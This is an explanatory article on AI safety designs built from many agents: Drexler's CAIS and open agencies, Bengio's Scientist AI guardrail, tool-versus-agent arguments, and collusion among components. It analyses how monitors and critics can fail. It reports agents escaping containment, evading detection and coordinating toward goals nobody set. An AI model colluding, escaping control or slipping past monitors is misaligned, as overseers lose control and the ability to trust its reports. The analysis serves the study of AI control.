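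The results were very different when the answer was spread over more documents than one agent could read, and they depended on how the work was divided. Three agents that split the documents between them, with a fourth to combine their findings, got 93.0% right. In a set of independent agents that used the same total resources, at least one was right only about 17% of the time. A group that organised itself scored 20.0%, partly because its members opened some of the same documents.

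He and colleagues also gave each of four agents part of the facts needed for a decision. The agents were right 95.9% of the time when they forwarded their facts, but 68.8% of the time when they exchanged answers and arguments for two rounds, because they tended to adopt conclusions that others had drawn from partial facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2% of the time, so splitting the facts helped little if one agent could have had them all. When groups had to organise themselves, they used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination.

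Smaller models can fail at this altogether. In a similar test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B each had part of the evidence and debated the answer. They were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The agents shared all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication between agents can improve accuracy: the agents hold different information, an outside check such as a test suite accepts correct changes and rejects wrong ones, or the agents run on different models that make different mistakes. Zhu and Cai likewise find dividing the work most defensible when the agents really differ, for example in their permissions, models or owners.

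Some reasons for dividing the work have nothing to do with accuracy. A company may require a second party to approve a payment, even if that slows the work, so that no one party can act alone. The break-even calculation leaves out that benefit.

By contrast, an "architect" and a "documentation writer" with the same model, tools and files as the builder would differ from it mainly in name. The company could merge such roles one at a time, keeping the total budget the same, and separate a role again only if the finished software got worse or the system accepted more requests it should refuse.

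## Proposals to build AI from narrow components

Some researchers would divide work among narrow components despite the drawbacks, because they think it is safer. They worry about a *superintelligent* agent, one far more capable than people, that pursues a goal its designers got wrong. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that a collection of AI services could provide the same capabilities without such an agent. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

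### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the idea that a service performs a bounded task and then stops. The task can be narrow even if the service has very broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, takes in one text and produces another, but it might translate better with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering. If its developers optimise it for quality and low cost, any computation that doesn't improve the translation is waste, including planning for the future.

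Drexler also separates the systems that perform tasks from the systems that develop them. A translation system in use never modifies itself and doesn't need the tools to build a better one. Its developers can gather data from every copy in use, train a new version and test it for its one purpose before they release it.

Developing AI is a set of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design and testing the result, and AI can take these over one at a time. Drexler (2019) argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides, that as AI automates more of AI research, each advance helps produce the next, even if no single system ever rewrites its own code.

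Broad capability comes from a development service, which builds a new service when no existing one can do a task. Drexler calls the result *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. The slides include the line "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Together, the services could eventually do any task, so the collection would be general even if none of its members were.

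Drexler offers this partly as a description of how companies already developed AI in 2019 and partly as advice to keep doing so.

### Why a collection need not act as one agent

People who discussed AI safety often assumed that a group of highly capable AI systems would behave like a single agent. The assumption drew on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. By this theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the average value of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score.

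Drexler replies that these conditions rule out very little. An agent that acts only once can't be inconsistent, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally. A translator can satisfy the theorem without any preference about what happens after the translation.

The theorem also doesn't give a group of agents a shared utility function. Suppose three services vote on when the software company should release a feature:

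| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Early | On time | Late |
| Scheduling | On time | Late | Early |
| Security | Late | Early | On time |

Each service has consistent preferences. But early beats on time by two votes to one, on time beats late, and late beats early. A utility function for the group would have to satisfy

*u*(early) > *u*(on time) > *u*(late) > *u*(early)

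which is impossible.

This invented example shows only that a group need not have a single goal. Such a group can still do harm, and a different voting rule could give it a single goal. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a system that behaves like a unified general agent, and that such behaviour might also emerge by accident. CAIS therefore gives designers a way to avoid building a powerful agent but doesn't guarantee that they will avoid it.

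### From narrow systems to narrow roles

Drexler's later work divides large projects by role. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay from Drexler's newsletter, describes four:

| Role | Who or what fills it |
|---|---|
| Proposing plans | Models that compete to write plans and criticise them |
| Choosing a plan | People, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems |
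| Carrying it out | Specialised agents with small tasks, budgets and deadlines |
| Overseeing the work | Separate systems that monitor progress and report to people |

One model writes an ambitious plan that it can't carry out itself, and other agents carry it out without choosing the goal. Human organisations already run large projects this way, and the arrangement resembles separation of duties.

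In an earlier essay, Drexler calls such a system an *open agency*. He accepts that a single agent may be better for tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving or playing a board game. An open agency is for long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. It is made of roles, and large models of any capability could fill all of them. The 2019 report had already distinguished what a service does from how it works, but in an open agency a component can have a narrow assignment without being narrow in its abilities.

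Drexler still expected small specialised models to become common. AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, gives an economic reason. Training cost grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and larger models need proportionally more text, so

training cost ∝ parameters²

For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion each, which is ten times as many parameters in total. General models would direct the specialists.

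The comparison treats every parameter as equally useful, but each specialist would have to use some of its capacity for the same basic language and reasoning. Drexler also acknowledges the burden of finding expert data and coordinating the models, which AI might reduce. He warns that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources even if it had few abilities of its own.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act in the world, and goals. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his coauthors propose a *Scientist AI* that would keep the intelligence but have very few ways to act and no goals.

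They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A classifier that learns only to predict accurately has no goal in this sense, but one whose designers give double weight to one category does. A model that learns only to predict text has no goal either, though later training with rewards typically gives it goals.

Scientist AI has two parts:

- The *world model* produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is.
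- The *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true.

The paper contains no equations, but the usual way to write this calculation is

P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

where the sum covers all the theories.

Suppose the software company asks whether a code change will delete customer records. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the code is sound, in which case the chance of deletion is 0.1%. The other is that the code fails when two people save at once, in which case the chance is 30%. The overall probability is

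0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 3.1%

A system that considered only the more likely theory would report 0.1% and miss nearly all the risk.

The world model also treats what people write as evidence rather than fact. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the author might be right, mistaken or lying. An AI trained to imitate people learns what they would say, whereas Scientist AI should estimate whether the sentence is true.

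Bengio and colleagues propose several protections against hidden goals. The training objective has one correct probability for each question, so a fully trained system couldn't choose an answer for the effects it would have. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. It can also make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist, so that an election forecast, for example, doesn't take into account its own influence on voters. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and much of their research plan deals with the resulting errors.

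One use of Scientist AI is as a *guardrail* for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the code change above.

The paper also describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and add the result to the next question. The same loop turns a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to check the questions and answers for danger, but say technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international agreements.

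*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define how much the world model should cover. To block harmful actions reliably, the model would have to predict how people behave as well as how physical objects do. A guardrail for an agent that emails customers would have to predict much more human behavior than one for an agent that only edits code.

### Progress since 2025

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit developing this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million (The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)).

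The Digital Journal article *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (July 2026) reported that LawZero had a formal safety case for an AI without goals that monitors other models and can block them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can identify the assumptions the monitor depends on, but tests are needed to measure how often a capable agent gets past it.

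In the short term, the 2025 plan calls for fine-tuning an existing model to generate explanations and using it as a guardrail. In the long term, it calls for training the inference machine from scratch. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be much safer because it would avoid the habits that existing models learn from imitating people and seeking rewards.

### Do agents outcompete tools?

The debate about AI without agency is older than either proposal. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. Such a tool would calculate the best action and display it, whereas an agent would also carry it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

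The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when one step stays the same:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time spent on the unchanged step)

Suppose an AI takes nine hours to write a feature and a person takes one hour to approve it. Even if the AI finished instantly, the whole process would be only ten times faster. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a company gains more by removing the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess, teams of a person and a computer once beat computers alone, but from about 2007 the human players' mistakes increasingly lost games for their teams.

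Gwern's second argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. A medical trial that adapts to its early results, for example, can sometimes finish with a fraction of the patients. An agent can also choose not to act, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. (Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.)

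*Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool may recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks for the best plan that uses the resources they control, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want this because their customers do.

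These arguments count against Karnofsky's tools more than against CAIS, because Drexler's services can include agents with bounded tasks. The remaining dispute is whether people will keep choosing the plans. Drexler argues that speed matters most for tactical decisions, while quality matters more for strategy, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. An hour spent on approval adds 10% to the time for a ten-hour feature but a negligible amount to a year-long project.

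Gwern also compares the best agent with the best tool only on performance. An agent that can choose when to act may be more capable but less safe, because it can choose badly.

Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents if it serves as a guardrail, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as any agent it guards. It could fall behind if agents learn better because they can act. They suggest that Scientist AI could use its probabilities to design informative experiments for others to carry out. Whether that is enough to keep up is unknown.

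So far, the market has favoured agents. Coding agents, for example, now edit files and run programs instead of just suggesting changes. But acting may not be the main source of their intelligence, since the language models behind them are still first trained to predict a fixed body of text.

### Tasks that are hard to divide

Richard Ngo discussed CAIS with Drexler over several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo's main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

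Some tasks are hard to divide among services. While writing his reply to Drexler, Ngo had to remember and update an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the reply. Learned systems also tend to outperform systems whose parts people design. Ngo argues that CAIS needs parts with known tasks, because otherwise each lobe of a human brain would count as a service. And if many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system.

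The services would also need an overseer to coordinate them. To plan and monitor large projects, it would need broad knowledge and the ability to work over long periods. If training gave the overseer a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Competition might also push people out. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice has little reason to stay, and the company might then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous.

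Ngo expects a unified agent to eventually overtake a system of services, even if the services came first. Ngo also thinks researchers should concentrate on the more dangerous kind of system, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths (4.5 points).

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises the different concern that services may be much better at meeting measurable goals than vague ones. A company can easily measure clicks, but it is hard to measure whether a website is good for its users. Well-behaved services could therefore strengthen some of the worst incentives in society.

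Drexler's roles partly answer Ngo's dilemma. A general model can fill each role, so the components need not be weak or learn the same abilities separately. But each component is then a powerful system that may be hard to make safe, which is the other half of the dilemma. Safety then has to come from limits on what each component can do and from checks between components.

The overseer in Drexler's scheme also has a limited job. It reports problems, while people choose and revise the plans. If AI replaces people in making those decisions, the four roles form a loop that plans, acts, observes the results and plans again. The system would then work much like a single agent, even if every part still had a narrow task.

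### Collusion between components

If all the components might be untrustworthy, they could collude to deceive people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts a chapter of the 2019 report that lists conditions that make collusion easy or hard. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a team that runs on copies of one model.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Copies of one model |
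|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Few | Many | Harder if the team is large |
| Effect of one honest component | Little | Collusion fails | Depends on the design |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Easier |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Depends on the design |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Single and mostly hidden | Easier in long projects |
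| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Probably easier |

Drexler argues that ordinary engineering already favours conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude. Developers want several independent proposals, critics that look for faults and few unnecessary connections between systems. They can also use fixed models that answer one question at a time and keep no memory of earlier ones. Any honest critic could then expose collusion among the other systems.

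Critics of this view reply that systems much more intelligent than people would find ways to cooperate that their designers hadn't foreseen. If the systems would all gain from deceiving people, each might predict, without exchanging messages, that the others would join in. Giving them different goals may not prevent this, because they could still all benefit from a deal.

This reply assumes that the components have lasting goals of their own. Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (AI Prospects) that developers optimise models for tasks, not for survival or power, so such goals depend on design choices. If he is right, most components would have nothing to gain from a plot. But if training does produce lasting goals, safety depends much more on limits to memory and communication, and long projects tend to loosen those limits.

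Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had set, such as cyberattacks. Designers can therefore no longer treat coordination as a problem only for superintelligent systems. The incidents don't show that Drexler's precautions fail, since the question is whether agents would coordinate in a system built to prevent it.

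Copies can also defeat a system of checks without colluding. Suppose ten critics examine a harmful plan, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If their judgments are independent, the plan gets past all ten with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

If they are copies that always make the same judgment, the probability is 70%, the same as with one critic.

By Drexler's conditions, the software company has little protection against its builder and reviewer colluding. There are only two of them, they may run on the same model, and they deal with each other repeatedly.

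### The forecasts in 2026

In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credited Drexler with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services rather than as one independent agent. Drexler likewise writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that multi-component systems have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central.

The record is more mixed when the forecasts are taken one by one:

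| Forecast | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Useful services come before a single superintelligent agent | Correct so far |
| Systems combine many components | Largely correct |
| Developers train and test a system, then release a version that doesn't change itself | Largely correct for model weights |
| Small specialised models do much of the work | Mostly wrong for language, reasoning and code, where general models dominate |
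| People choose the plans | Mixed, since agents often plan their own work |

The biggest surprise was how general language models became, and Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that he had "no idea" they would be so strong and general. Developers do train specialist models, but they often merge them into one model afterwards, as Ngo's point about shared abilities would suggest.

These general models still often work in large teams. In 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by one agent.

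### Whether copies of one model count

Copies of a general model, each given a narrow task, could fit Drexler's open agency, which lets large models fill every role. But a program has to enforce the roles by limiting each agent's time, budget and permissions, and people have to choose the plan.

Copies of one model assigned different roles fit Drexler's 2019 proposal less well. In that proposal, developers could build and test each service separately, for one purpose. Copies of one model probably share any flaw, and testing one as a reviewer doesn't show what it would do if an attacker or another agent gave it a different task. The copies also lack the diversity that Drexler relies on to prevent collusion.

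The overall goal matters too. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on a problem with a definite end, and a computer checked the proof, so people could know the result was correct without trusting the agents. If a company told the same 10,000 agents to increase its profits, each might still have a narrow task, but the work would have no definite end and no program could check whether the result was good. That team would be much closer to the open-ended agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.
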